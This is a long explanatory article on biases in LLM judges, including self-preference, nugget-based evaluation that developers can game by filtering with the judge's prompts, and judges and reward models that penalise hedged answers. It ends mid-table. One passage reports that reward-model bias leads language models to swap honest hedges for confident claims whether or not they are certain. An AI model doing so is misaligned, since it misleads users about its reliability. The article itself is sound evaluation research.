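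Li and colleagues also ran a test with human labels. They collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and measured the judge's mistakes in each direction:

error bias = rate of wrongly choosing the related model − rate of wrongly choosing the other model

The error bias is how often the judge chose the related model when that model should have lost, minus how often the judge chose the rival when the related model should have won. It was 17.8 percentage points. Rewriting the answers did not reduce it, and asking the judge to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's output using a separate set of examples worked best, reducing it to 7.3. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so some of the bias may come from a general preference for the way these models write.

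The evidence from real leaderboards is weaker. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to show that leakage was the cause.

### Facts that people choose

One defence is to have people decide what a good answer must contain. In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz of the University of New Hampshire recommends that experts list the essential facts, called nuggets, and that a language model only check whether each answer contains them. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget might be the question "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" with its correct answers. A report that covers 12 of 15 nuggets has a nugget recall of 0.8.

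In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this defence against developers who know something about the evaluation. They built Crucible, a RAG system that drafts its own nuggets, finds sentences in documents that address them and assembles a report with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, checks each sentence of a report for nuggets and for support from its citation. Crucible and the judge both used Llama 3.3 70B. The test used 19 report requests from TREC 2024, each typically with 10 to 20 nuggets that assessors had written without help from a language model.

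Knowing the general method of evaluation seemed to help. Crucible scored between 16% and 100% higher, depending on the measure, than GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for a different evaluation. The two systems differ in other ways, though, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

In a cleaner experiment, Crucible ran the judge's own prompts on its draft sentences and dropped those that failed. Filtering with the citation prompt raised the judge's score for citation support (the share of citations that back up their sentence) by 18% to 20%. Filtering for nuggets made the reports denser in relevant facts, but often lowered recall because it also removed sentences that covered nuggets on the assessors' list.

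The largest gains came when the researchers replaced Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' real ones, to imitate a system that predicted the list perfectly. Recall rose by 44–59%, and with the filters added, all four of the judge's measures reached 0.97 to 0.99. Some of Crucible's own nuggets did match real ones, including how much a court ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff, but a perfect match is an extreme case. In a TREC 2025 track, improving the system's nuggets raised recall only from 0.27 to 0.33.

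The weakness of this experiment is that the system had access to the test in advance. Its near-perfect recall doesn't necessarily mean the language model judged badly, because a person checking the same reports against the same nuggets would probably have found most of them too.

The human check on these gains covered only two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one that used both the judge's prompts and the real nuggets. The researchers who compared them couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, although one researcher trusted the citations more in the second report.

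In one TREC 2025 track, which used the automatic judge Auto-ARGUE, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Scores varied much more under human checking than under Auto-ARGUE, but the tracks set different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

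Nuggets therefore protect a benchmark only if developers can't see them or predict them with a language model. The 2025 RAG track met this condition only in part, judging by *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Two versions of GPT-4.1 drafted and refined a list of subtopics for each query, which people then reviewed and edited where necessary. Human assessors graded each passage by how many subtopics it covered, giving 2 out of 4 for one subtopic and full marks for four or more. But a system that asked GPT-4.1 to break down the query might well search for the same subtopics. The track's baseline search also included an LLM reranker, so teams that relied on that search started with results that a language model had ranked for relevance.

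Keeping nuggets secret makes a benchmark harder to reuse. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) provides human-made rubrics for reports that help readers judge the news, and an automatic judge that scores future systems against them. The judge's rankings of past entries agreed well with human rankings, but developers can now read the rubrics and build systems to match them. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing tests through platforms that keep the evaluation hidden from developers.

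### Can developers copy every safeguard?

In the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz argues that developers can build into their systems any safeguard that an evaluator uses. For example, they can train a system against a panel of judges or many versions of a prompt. Human judgment is her one exception, so she wants every round of evaluation to include fresh human labels on the current systems.

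The argument is convincing for panels and prompts, but less so for hidden labels. Dietz includes hidden labels among the safeguards that developers can copy, yet *Insider Knowledge* recommends secrecy. The two positions are compatible if the labels' source matters. If a language model wrote the labels, a developer can get similar ones from a similar model, but a human assessor's unpublished choices are harder to reproduce. Developers can also train on human labels once they are public, so those labels still need to be new or secret.

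Programmatic signals are even easier to copy than an LLM judge. A developer can run a regular expression or a unit test millions of times at almost no cost, and keep changing the system until it passes. The harm depends on how closely the signal matches what users want. A higher hedge count doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. But if a program sorts every list correctly, it is a good sorting program, even if its developer only wanted to pass the tests.

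A developer can also cheat on a unit test. If the test always uses the list 3, 1, 2, a program can return 1, 2, 3 without sorting anything. The evaluator can fix this by generating thousands of new lists, because the same rule determines the right answer for all of them. New queries wouldn't fix a biased LLM judge, because it would apply the same bias to each one.

Systems can also come to match an LLM judge by accident, through shared training data or a popular reranker. An accidental match is less likely with a regular expression, but a system's hedge count can still shift unintentionally if developers train the system on another signal, such as an LLM judge's score, that rewards or penalizes the same words.

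## Judges that mark down answers expressing doubt

Researchers often train language models to be honest about when they are unsure. If a judge marks down hedged answers, such a model will score lower than an equally accurate model that hedges less. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges for this bias with EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges or boosters (words that signal certainty, such as "definitely") to answers of known correctness and checks whether the judge changes its verdict.

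### How EMBER works

The question-answering part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, half by GPT-4 and half by Microsoft's New Bing, with human labels for correctness. GPT-4o wrote a hedged and a boosted version of each answer, and the researchers corrected about 2% of its edits by hand. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and marks that version correct or incorrect.

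The instruction-following part contains 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a subtly wrong one. Each answer can be plain, hedged or boosted, which gives nine combinations. One of the hedged answers is "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." The judge has to pick the right answer, and it sees every pair in both orders to cancel position bias. GPT-4o is one of the five judges, but it wrote both answers in each pair, so self-preference shouldn't favour either.

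The markers are the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that earlier research found most often in language models' output, and EMBER uses each about as often as those models did. The most common hedge is "I'm not sure", and the most common booster is "I am confident".

A marker leaves the answer as right or wrong as it was, so it shouldn't change the verdict. The verdict switch rate is the percentage of verdicts that change anyway:

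verdict switch rate = correct-to-incorrect changes + incorrect-to-correct changes

On GPT-4's correct answers, hedges changed 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right. Its switch rate was therefore 19.8%, and its accuracy fell by the difference, 19.0 points. The switch rate also counts changes that cancel out in the accuracy. Llama 3 8B was only 1.9 points more accurate when comparing two hedged answers than when comparing two plain ones, but it switched 22.1% of its verdicts.

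### Judges reject hedged answers, right or wrong

These are the percentages of GPT-4's answers that each judge graded correctly.

| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
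| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

The figures for GPT-4 Turbo differ from those in the paper's main table, where its results for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped. The table shows its accuracy on right answers rising from 86.5% to 88.5% with hedges, and Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that favours answers with markers. But their appendix reports a fall in both question collections, from 84.5% to 81.0% and from 98.0% to 95.1%. Combined, these give the 91.7% and 88.5% that the main table lists under wrong answers, so with the columns corrected, GPT-4 Turbo is not an exception.

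All five judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers contained hedges. This points to a bias against hedging, because if the hedges had only made judging less accurate, the judges would probably have accepted more wrong answers.

The penalty was smaller for New Bing's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the correct ones fell from 88.9% to 82.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 92.4% to 66.6%. Boosters lowered accuracy less than hedges did. On GPT-4's correct answers, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by 4.9.

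Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. Llama 3 70B was much less sensitive than Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4o lost far more accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

GPT-4o did better when it had to choose between two answers. It picked the right one in 93.3% of pairs when both were plain, in 88.3% when only the right answer had a hedge, and in 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%, so it did slightly worse than chance when only the right answer had a hedge.

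### Is the penalty a mistake?

A judge might have a good reason to reject some hedged answers. EMBER's hedges include "I don't know" and "Seems unlikely", and an answer that opens with either arguably no longer makes the same claim. But these two phrases make up only about 11% of the hedges, so rejecting every answer that contained one would explain at most 11 points of GPT-4o's 19-point loss.

People seemed to ignore the hedges. Nine annotators graded the same 100 answers in three groups of three, and each group saw only one version of the answers (plain, boosted or hedged). Their average accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones.

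The human test has only 300 judgments per condition, though, so chance alone could easily shift the difference by about 5 points either way. The human figures also combine right and wrong answers, which hides part of any penalty. On the same combined measure, over all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points and Llama 3 70B's by about 1. The test therefore suggests that people penalise hedges less than GPT-4o does, but it can't show whether they differ from Llama 3 70B.

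Lee and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt with Llama 3 70B. One warned the judge that markers might be deceptive, and the other asked it to reason before giving its verdict. Both helped when the judge compared two answers. Hedging only the right answer had lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points, and the drop shrank to 14.2 points with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. On GPT-4's right answers in the question-answering part, both changes increased the penalty for hedging, from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. An evaluator who asks the judge to reason first should therefore check the effect on each task.

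### What the bias does to a benchmark of honesty

A benchmark meant to reward honesty can penalise it. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One states every answer plainly, while the other hedges its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its right ones, so its readers know which 40 to check. If GPT-4o judged both models as it did in EMBER, the plain model would score about 78 and the hedging model about 73. The hedging model's developer could gain those five points by removing every hedge, which would make the model less useful and no more accurate.

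Hedges can reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues had Llama 3 70B compare the answers of a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when both sets of answers were plain, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers and changed nothing else. The lost wins are not necessarily all mistakes, because both answers in some pairs may have been right, and a judge could then reasonably prefer the plain one.

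Adding more judges won't correct this bias, or any other, if the judges share it. Suppose two judges each reject 26 of 100 right answers because the answers contain hedges. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 62 answers. If they rejected the same 26, they would agree on all 100 and still be wrong about 26.

EMBER's five judges all lean the same way. On average, they accepted 91.4% of GPT-4's right answers without hedges and 75.8% with them.

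Developers can also train the same bias into the systems they test. They often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the accuracy of reward models dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages language models to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not they are certain. A judge with the same bias would count the missing hedges as an improvement. This circularity comes from a shared training signal and can occur even if the judge and the reward model come from different companies.

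### Finding the bias with a marker count

Evaluators can look for this bias with a program that counts hedges. They first need a set of answers whose correctness they know from human labels or an answer key. The program sorts these into answers with and without hedges, and the evaluator compares how often the judge accepts the right ones in each group:

hedge penalty = share of right unhedged answers accepted − share of right hedged answers accepted

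For GPT-4o on GPT-4's answers, this is 92.7 − 73.7, or 19.0 points. Unlike a second LLM judge, the program can't share the bias.

A test for bias against hedging has to compare answers of the same correctness, because models tend to hedge more when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Suppose an unbiased judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, hedged or not. It would accept about 52% of the hedged answers in that study and 66% of the unhedged ones. This 14-point gap exists only because more of the hedged answers are wrong, but it could be mistaken for a bias against hedging.

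Overall accuracy can also hide a judge's bias against hedging. If only 20 of 100 answers were right, hedging all 100 would raise GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 84.2% to 85.6% at its EMBER rates, because the extra wrong answers it caught would outnumber the extra right answers it rejected.

When a model hedges on its own, the effect of the hedge on the judge is hard to separate from the difficulty of the question, because the model may hedge mostly on hard questions, where the judge makes more mistakes anyway. EMBER avoids this problem by grading the same answer with and without a marker, but a judge may react differently to EMBER's stock phrases than to hedges a model chose itself. An evaluator can avoid both problems by removing the hedge from a model's own answer and having the judge grade it again.

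Small penalties take large samples to detect. With 100 correct answers in each group, a 19-point gap like GPT-4o's would clearly exceed chance variation. Estimating a 3-point penalty to within ±3 points would take about 730 answers per group.

The program also needs a suitable list of hedges. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "perhaps" and "might" but not "I'm not sure", the most common hedge in EMBER.

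EMBER covers only English, and translating a list of markers is not enough to cover other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of the markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers were hedges, while 80% of those in its Mandarin answers were boosters. A judge that marked down hedges in every language could therefore penalise Japanese answers for following normal usage.

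### Newer judges

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that included several judges from 2025. They started with 351 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. They then had a language model make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive, and measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

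| Judge | Right verdicts that became wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4 |

Prometheus 7B did worst, even though it was trained specifically for judging. The stronger 2025 models did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but may be no more robust than GPT-4o. In the most similar EMBER condition, which paired a hedged right answer with a confidently worded wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed about 21% of its right verdicts and GPT-4o about 4%. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

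This test's design could skew the results in either direction. It changed both answers, so it can't distinguish a penalty for doubt from a reward for confidence. It also counts random changes of verdict as bias. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human choice. This removed pairs whose meaning had changed, but it would also have removed any pair in which the assertive tone led Gemini to pick the other answer. The reported rates may therefore be too low for judges that share Gemini's bias.

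Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models on pairs of summaries with the same content. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards it. The shift shrank to between 0 and 2% when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring. Part of this improvement may come from ties, which became far more common under this procedure. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but more ties wouldn't help a judge choose between a right and a wrong answer. EMBER's judges, by contrast, slightly penalised boosters, perhaps because phrases such as "My certainty level for this answer is high" sound unnatural.

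In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every language model tested scored hedged job-interview answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276. An employer might reasonably value confidence in an interview, so this is weaker evidence of error than rejecting a correct answer would be.

The evidence on the newest judges is indirect. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other LLM judges from 2026 for nine biases, which did not include hedging. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition alone, a correction that EMBER's switch rate lacks. The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so at least one well-known bias has nearly disappeared.

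Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased overall, but they tended to make errors on the same prompts as the decision models. Tone can therefore still affect automatic judging. Running EMBER on the 2026 judges, with every prompt sent twice, would show whether they still penalise hedges.

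## Counting hedges with regular expressions

A program that sorts answers into hedged and unhedged needs a list of hedge words and rules for finding them in a text. Comparing how much different models hedge also requires a formula that turns the counts into a score. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* publishes all three in enough detail for anyone to rebuild its counter.

The study used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each gave a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. The researchers then changed each dispute in eleven ways, for example by retelling it in the third person, and asked again. They used the counter to see whether the explanations became more or less assertive.

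### Word lists and matching rules

The study counts twelve hedges and seven boosters. An asterisk stands for any further letters.

- Hedges: seem*, appear*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain
- Boosters: clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely

As a regular expression, the hedge list looks like this:

`\b(seem\w*|appear\w*|might|could|may|perhaps|possibly|maybe|probably|likely|unclear|uncertain)\b`

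`\b` marks the edge of a word. Without it, the pattern would find "may" inside "dismay". The wildcard `\w*` lets the pattern count "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". Matching ignores case so that the counter catches "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence.

To handle negation, the counter also skips a marker if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" is among the three words before it. Without this rule, it would count "clearly" as a booster in "The neighbour was not clearly at fault", even though the sentence expresses doubt.

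The score is called net stance:

net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

An 80-word explanation with one booster and three hedges scores −2.5. The study leaves out explanations of fewer than 20 words, in which a single marker would move the score by more than 5 points.

Subtracting one count from the other loses information. An explanation with four hedges and four boosters scores zero, and so does one with no markers, though they would read very differently, so the two counts are worth reporting separately as well.

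### Errors on ordinary sentences

The rules are easy to apply but can easily give misleading scores. For example, this 21-word text scores as extremely tentative: "The drug was approved in May and could be taken with food. I would put the chance of relapse near 60%." The counter finds two hedges and no boosters, so the score is −2 / 21 × 100, or −9.5. By comparison, QwQ-32B, the model that hedged most in the study, used 3.91 hedges per 100 words in its reasoning.

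Neither match expresses doubt, though. "May" is a month, and "could" describes what patients were able to do. The 60% chance does express uncertainty, but it contains none of the listed words.

The program can easily avoid counting the month of May as a hedge by matching "may" only in lower case, while still ignoring case for the other words. This would miss only the rare hedge that opens a sentence with "May".

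The percentage is harder to match. The pattern `\b(chance|probability|odds)\b[^.]*\d+\s?%` finds "chance", "probability" or "odds" followed by a percentage in the same sentence, so it would catch the example. It would also match "The chance of relapse fell by 60%", which reports a change rather than doubt. It would miss "a 60% chance", where the number comes first, and "a chance of 6.5%", because `[^.]*` can't match past the decimal point.

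No simple pattern can separate the uses of "could" that hedge from those that don't. The word has the same form and position in "It could be taken with food" and "It could be a side effect", and only the meaning shows that the second is a hedge.

Here are some other sentences that the counter would get wrong.

| Sentence | Counter's result | What the sentence expresses |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that she lied. | No marker | Doubt that she lied |
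| He is not likely to pay. | No marker | Doubt that he will pay |
| You could have called her. | One hedge | A reproach |
| His remarks about her appearance were cruel. | One hedge | A firm judgment |
| No, he clearly lied. | No marker | Certainty |
| That cannot possibly be true. | One hedge | Certainty |
| Her brother says she definitely owes him money. | One booster | The brother's certainty |

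The counter misses "unlikely" because it only matches "likely" at the start of a word. It finds "likely" in "not likely" but discards it under the negation rule, which was meant to stop "not clearly" from counting as certainty. The counter therefore treats "She probably told the truth" as a hedge but not "It is unlikely that she lied", which means nearly the same thing.

"Appearance" counts as a hedge because of the wildcard in `appear*`. "Cannot possibly" also counts because "cannot" is not on the list of negations, assuming the program matches only whole words. The program would have skipped "can't possibly".

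Quotation causes a different kind of error, in which the marker does express doubt or certainty, but not the writer's. The study keeps quoted text because the explanations seldom contain quotations and manual inspection showed little effect on the averages. That is reasonable for one-paragraph verdicts, but it would not be for summaries of news articles or court cases, where much of the doubt and certainty belongs to the people described. Deleting everything inside quotation marks would help, but it would still leave reported speech that has no quotation marks.

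Word lists also depend on how a language marks doubt. An English list matches nothing in a German answer full of "vielleicht" (perhaps), so the answer scores zero, the same as a neutral one. In Turkish, a verb ending can mean "may", as in "gelebilir" (he or she may come), so whole-word matching doesn't work. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, which breaks both the word-edge rule and the word count in the formula. A program for Turkish or Japanese has to split the text into words or word parts before it can count hedges.

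### Precision, recall and text length

Two measures describe how well a counter works:

precision = matches that express doubt / all matches

recall = expressions of doubt that the counter matches / all expressions of doubt

In the drug example, both are zero. The counter made two matches and neither was right, and it missed the only expression of doubt.

If people label a sample of text, an evaluator can estimate the true rate of hedging:

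estimated rate = counted rate × precision / recall

Suppose the counter finds 2 hedges per 100 words in one model's answers and 1 per 100 in another's. The first model mostly writes "might" and "perhaps", so the counter's precision and recall are both 0.9, and the estimated true rate is still 2. The second tends to use phrases such as "I'm not sure", which aren't on the list. Precision is also 0.9 for its answers, but recall is only 0.3, so the estimated rate is 3, higher than the first model's even though the count is half as high.

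A counter with modest precision and recall can still rank models correctly if it makes the same errors on all of them. The ranking may be wrong if the models have different habits of phrasing, because the counter's errors may then differ between models. Evaluators need a labelled sample from each model to check for this, since a single overall precision figure would hide the difference.

The overall hedge rate also depends on how the program combines answers of different lengths. One hedge in a 20-word answer is a rate of 5 per 100 words, and one hedge in a 180-word answer is a rate of 0.56. Averaging the two rates gives 2.8 and weights short and long answers equally. Dividing total hedges by total words gives 2 in 200, or 1 per 100. Neither method is wrong, but their results aren't comparable.

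Longer answers can also lower a model's hedge rate. If a model answers "It might be 53" and adds 200 words of background on prime numbers, the rate drops to about 0.5 per 100 words, although the answer itself is just as hedged. For factual questions, it may be better to count markers only in the sentence that gives the answer.

### Validation of the short list

The published validation mostly concerns words that the researchers left out of the hedge count. They considered including "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", and checked 200 random occurrences by hand. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest attributed a quality to a feeling, as in "It's reasonable to feel upset". None of the 200 was a hedge, so the true share of hedges among uses of these words is probably below 1.5%.

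Leaving these words out was clearly right. They occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, several times the size of any change in tone that the study later reports. A constant rate would have cancelled out when the researchers compared explanations, but any change in how often models used "reasonable" to describe a reaction would have looked like a change in confidence.

The study also excluded "would" and "should", which often express obligation or a hypothetical case, and "however", which organises a text. But it gives no precision or recall for the words it kept. "Could" is an obvious concern, because explanations of who behaved badly are likely to contain reproaches such as "You could have told her sooner". Checking 200 occurrences of "could" would have been just as easy and more useful.

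### What the score showed about the explanations

The researchers compared each explanation with the same model's explanation of the original dispute. These are the average changes in net stance.

| Change to the dispute | Change in net stance |
|---|---|
| Retold in the third person | +0.082 |
| Retold in the first person, without forum slang | +0.048 |
| Additions that favour the narrator | +0.013 to +0.031 |
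| Irrelevant edits, such as a different time of day | −0.025 to 0.000 |
| Additions that count against the narrator | −0.046 to −0.014 |

On this evidence, models wrote slightly more assertively about disputes told in the third person and slightly more tentatively when the narrator admitted a fault or said that friends disapproved. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* concludes that the way a user tells a story affects how much authority the advice carries.

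The changes are very small, however. The explanations averaged about 91 words, so a rise of 0.082 per 100 words means one more booster or one fewer hedge in every thirteen explanations, which few users would notice. The study calls the effect of the irrelevant edits negligible, and most of the changes from adding a remark for or against the narrator are hardly larger.

The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers changed the model's instructions when they retold a dispute in the third person. For the original posts, the model chose from the forum's own verdicts, such as "Not the Asshole", and for the retold versions it chose from labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Elsewhere in the study, moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, so the new labels could easily have affected the tone.

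Verdicts changed in 27.3% of the third-person versions, and a different verdict requires a different explanation. A model that switches from "You could have told her sooner" to "Neither of them is at fault" uses one fewer hedge by the counter's rules but may be no more confident. The study is also inconsistent about the first-person versions, reporting a rise of 0.048 and then describing their explanations as more hedged.

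The researchers also counted markers in reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before they answer. QwQ-32B hedged the most, but only 14.0% of its traces contained a serious attempt to test its own conclusion, compared with 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21.5% for DeepSeek R1. QwQ tended to list alternatives with phrases such as "but wait" and did little to examine them.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled which attempts were serious. Its labels matched a human check in 79% of cases (a kappa of 0.58), so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the gap between 14% and 50% is too wide to be only labelling error. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, but in this case the model that sounded least sure also did the least to check itself.

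### Longer lists and different rankings

A longer list should find more of the doubt in a text, but it also brings in more words that only sometimes express doubt. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) compiled 65 expressions of certainty and 70 hedges by hand. The lists include phrases that a short list would miss, such as "without a doubt" and "from what I gather". They also include "must", "always" and "strongly" as signs of certainty, and "relatively" and "somewhat" as hedges.

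Many uses of these words have nothing to do with how sure the writer is. "Tenants must give notice" states an obligation, and "a relatively small town" describes a size. Such uses were likely in this study, in which groups of two, three or five models discussed online comments and tried to agree on a short label for each comment's theme. A model that wrote "The commenter strongly objects" would gain a point for certainty, although "strongly" describes the commenter's feelings.

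The score has the same form as net stance but divides by tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Mistral was the most assertive of the five models and DeepSeek the most hedged. But the researchers had left DeepSeek's reasoning text in its output, while the other models' outputs contained only finished answers. They suggest that the reasoning text may partly explain DeepSeek's low score.

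All five models became more assertive over the rounds of discussion, which Parfenova and colleagues describe as consistent with growing certainty. They note that the score measures how assertive the language reads, not true certainty. Copying could produce the same trend. Each model saw summaries of what the others had written, and their wording became more alike from round to round, so an assertive phrase from one model could have spread to the rest.

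The choice of list can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented answers of 25 words each:

- Answer A: "Tenants must always give notice in writing, and they must keep a copy. The landlord might accept an email, but a letter is much safer."
- Answer B: "Notice periods are relatively short in this city, and the rules are somewhat stricter for furnished flats. A letter is clearly the safer choice here."

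The scores below are per 100 words. The second row uses only words that Parfenova and colleagues print as examples from their lists.

| Word list | Answer A | Answer B | More assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list (19 entries) | −4 | +4 | B |
| Longer lists (135 entries) | +8 | −4 | A |

The short list finds only "might" in answer A and "clearly" in answer B. The longer lists also find two uses of "must" and one of "always" in A, and "relatively" and "somewhat" in B. B therefore appears more confident with the short list, but A does with the longer ones.

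Real answers are longer and more varied, so some of these differences would average out. Differences in habit would remain, for example if one model gives more instructions and so writes "must" more often. Evaluators can check for this by removing one word at a time from the count and recomputing the scores. Removing "must" lowers answer A's score from 8 to 0, but A stays ahead. Removing "always" as well leaves the two answers tied at −4. If a ranking of real models depends on one or two words, evaluators should read those words in context before trusting the ranking.

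Freezing the list of hedge words before looking at the results also helps. Hundreds of lists are defensible, and a researcher who tries several could unintentionally pick the one that gives the most interesting ranking.

### Word lists written by language models

A hedge counter doesn't use a language model to score text, but a language model may have helped to build it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of hedges obtained from language models. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the sources, while the appendix mentions only Claude. The list runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". It is meant to help a system rewrite answers so that their wording matches how likely they are to be right, but a counter could also use it.

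Language models also decided what each phrase means:

1. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 20 sentences with the phrase, starting from simple statements such as "It rains tomorrow".
2. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, from 0 to 100. That makes up to 180 ratings per phrase.
3. The researchers fitted a curve, called a beta distribution, to the ratings, which gave each phrase an average confidence and a spread.

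The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α / (α + β). A phrase with α = 8 and β = 2 has an average of 0.8, and so does one with α = 80 and β = 20. The second curve is narrower (a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12), which means the raters agreed more closely about that phrase.

A program could use readers' ratings to give each phrase its own weight, whereas plain counting treats "probably" and "possibly" as the same amount of doubt. It could also use the spread of those ratings to give less weight to phrases that readers interpret in different ways.

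The drawback is that the weights are model judgments. Suppose all three raters rate "I dare say" as 90% confident, while most people would say 60%. A counter that used these ratings would make the same mistake every time. If one of the raters, say Qwen3 8B, were also the judge in a benchmark, the judge and the counter would share the error, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Something similar happens in the paper's own evaluation, because the three models that rated the phrases also rated the rewritten answers. If they wrongly took "I dare say" to express 90% confidence, the system would add the phrase to answers that were 90% likely to be right, and the evaluation would show a perfect match between wording and accuracy. The paper reports that rewriting improved calibration by up to 58%, but some of that improvement may appear only when these three models do the rating.

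To tie the models' ratings to human opinion, Yeh and colleagues listed phrases in the prompt with the average confidence that people had assigned to each. In a separate check, the models ranked phrases much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order). But the phrases in the prompt and the human ratings in the check came from the same earlier study. If the two sets overlapped, the models had seen some of the answers, and the correlation overstates how well the models rate phrases that people never rated.

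Models can still help by suggesting phrases, since a person compiling a list is likely to forget some. It is safer to have people rate the suggestions, and to exclude any model that wrote or rated the list from the benchmark, both as a judge and as a model being tested. Without that exclusion, a model asked for hedges may well list the ones it uses itself, and the counter would then find a larger share of the hedges in that model's answers than in other models' answers.

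### A benchmark scored only by patterns

GOLD shows how a score can be circular even when no language model is involved in the scoring. It is a set of instructions for a model to be more open about its evidence and uncertainty. Its developer tested it on 11 commercial models with 100 scientific questions from five fields, and scored the answers with a 993-line program built from regular expressions.

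The only account of the test used here is the developer's forum post, and its figures have not been independently confirmed. The forum automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited by a language model, but that has no bearing on whether the results are right. The developer also has a commercial interest in the results, because ONTO, the project behind GOLD, sells access to the instructions for $30,000 or $114,000 a year, with a limited free version.

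The models scored an average of 0.92 out of 10 without GOLD. Adding it raised the weakest model's score from 0.53 to 5.38. The post presents this tenfold gain as evidence of better "epistemic quality", which roughly means how well an answer shows the basis for its claims.

The trouble is that the instructions ask for the same things that the program counts.

| Instruction in GOLD | What the program measures | Without GOLD | With GOLD |
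|---|---|---|---|
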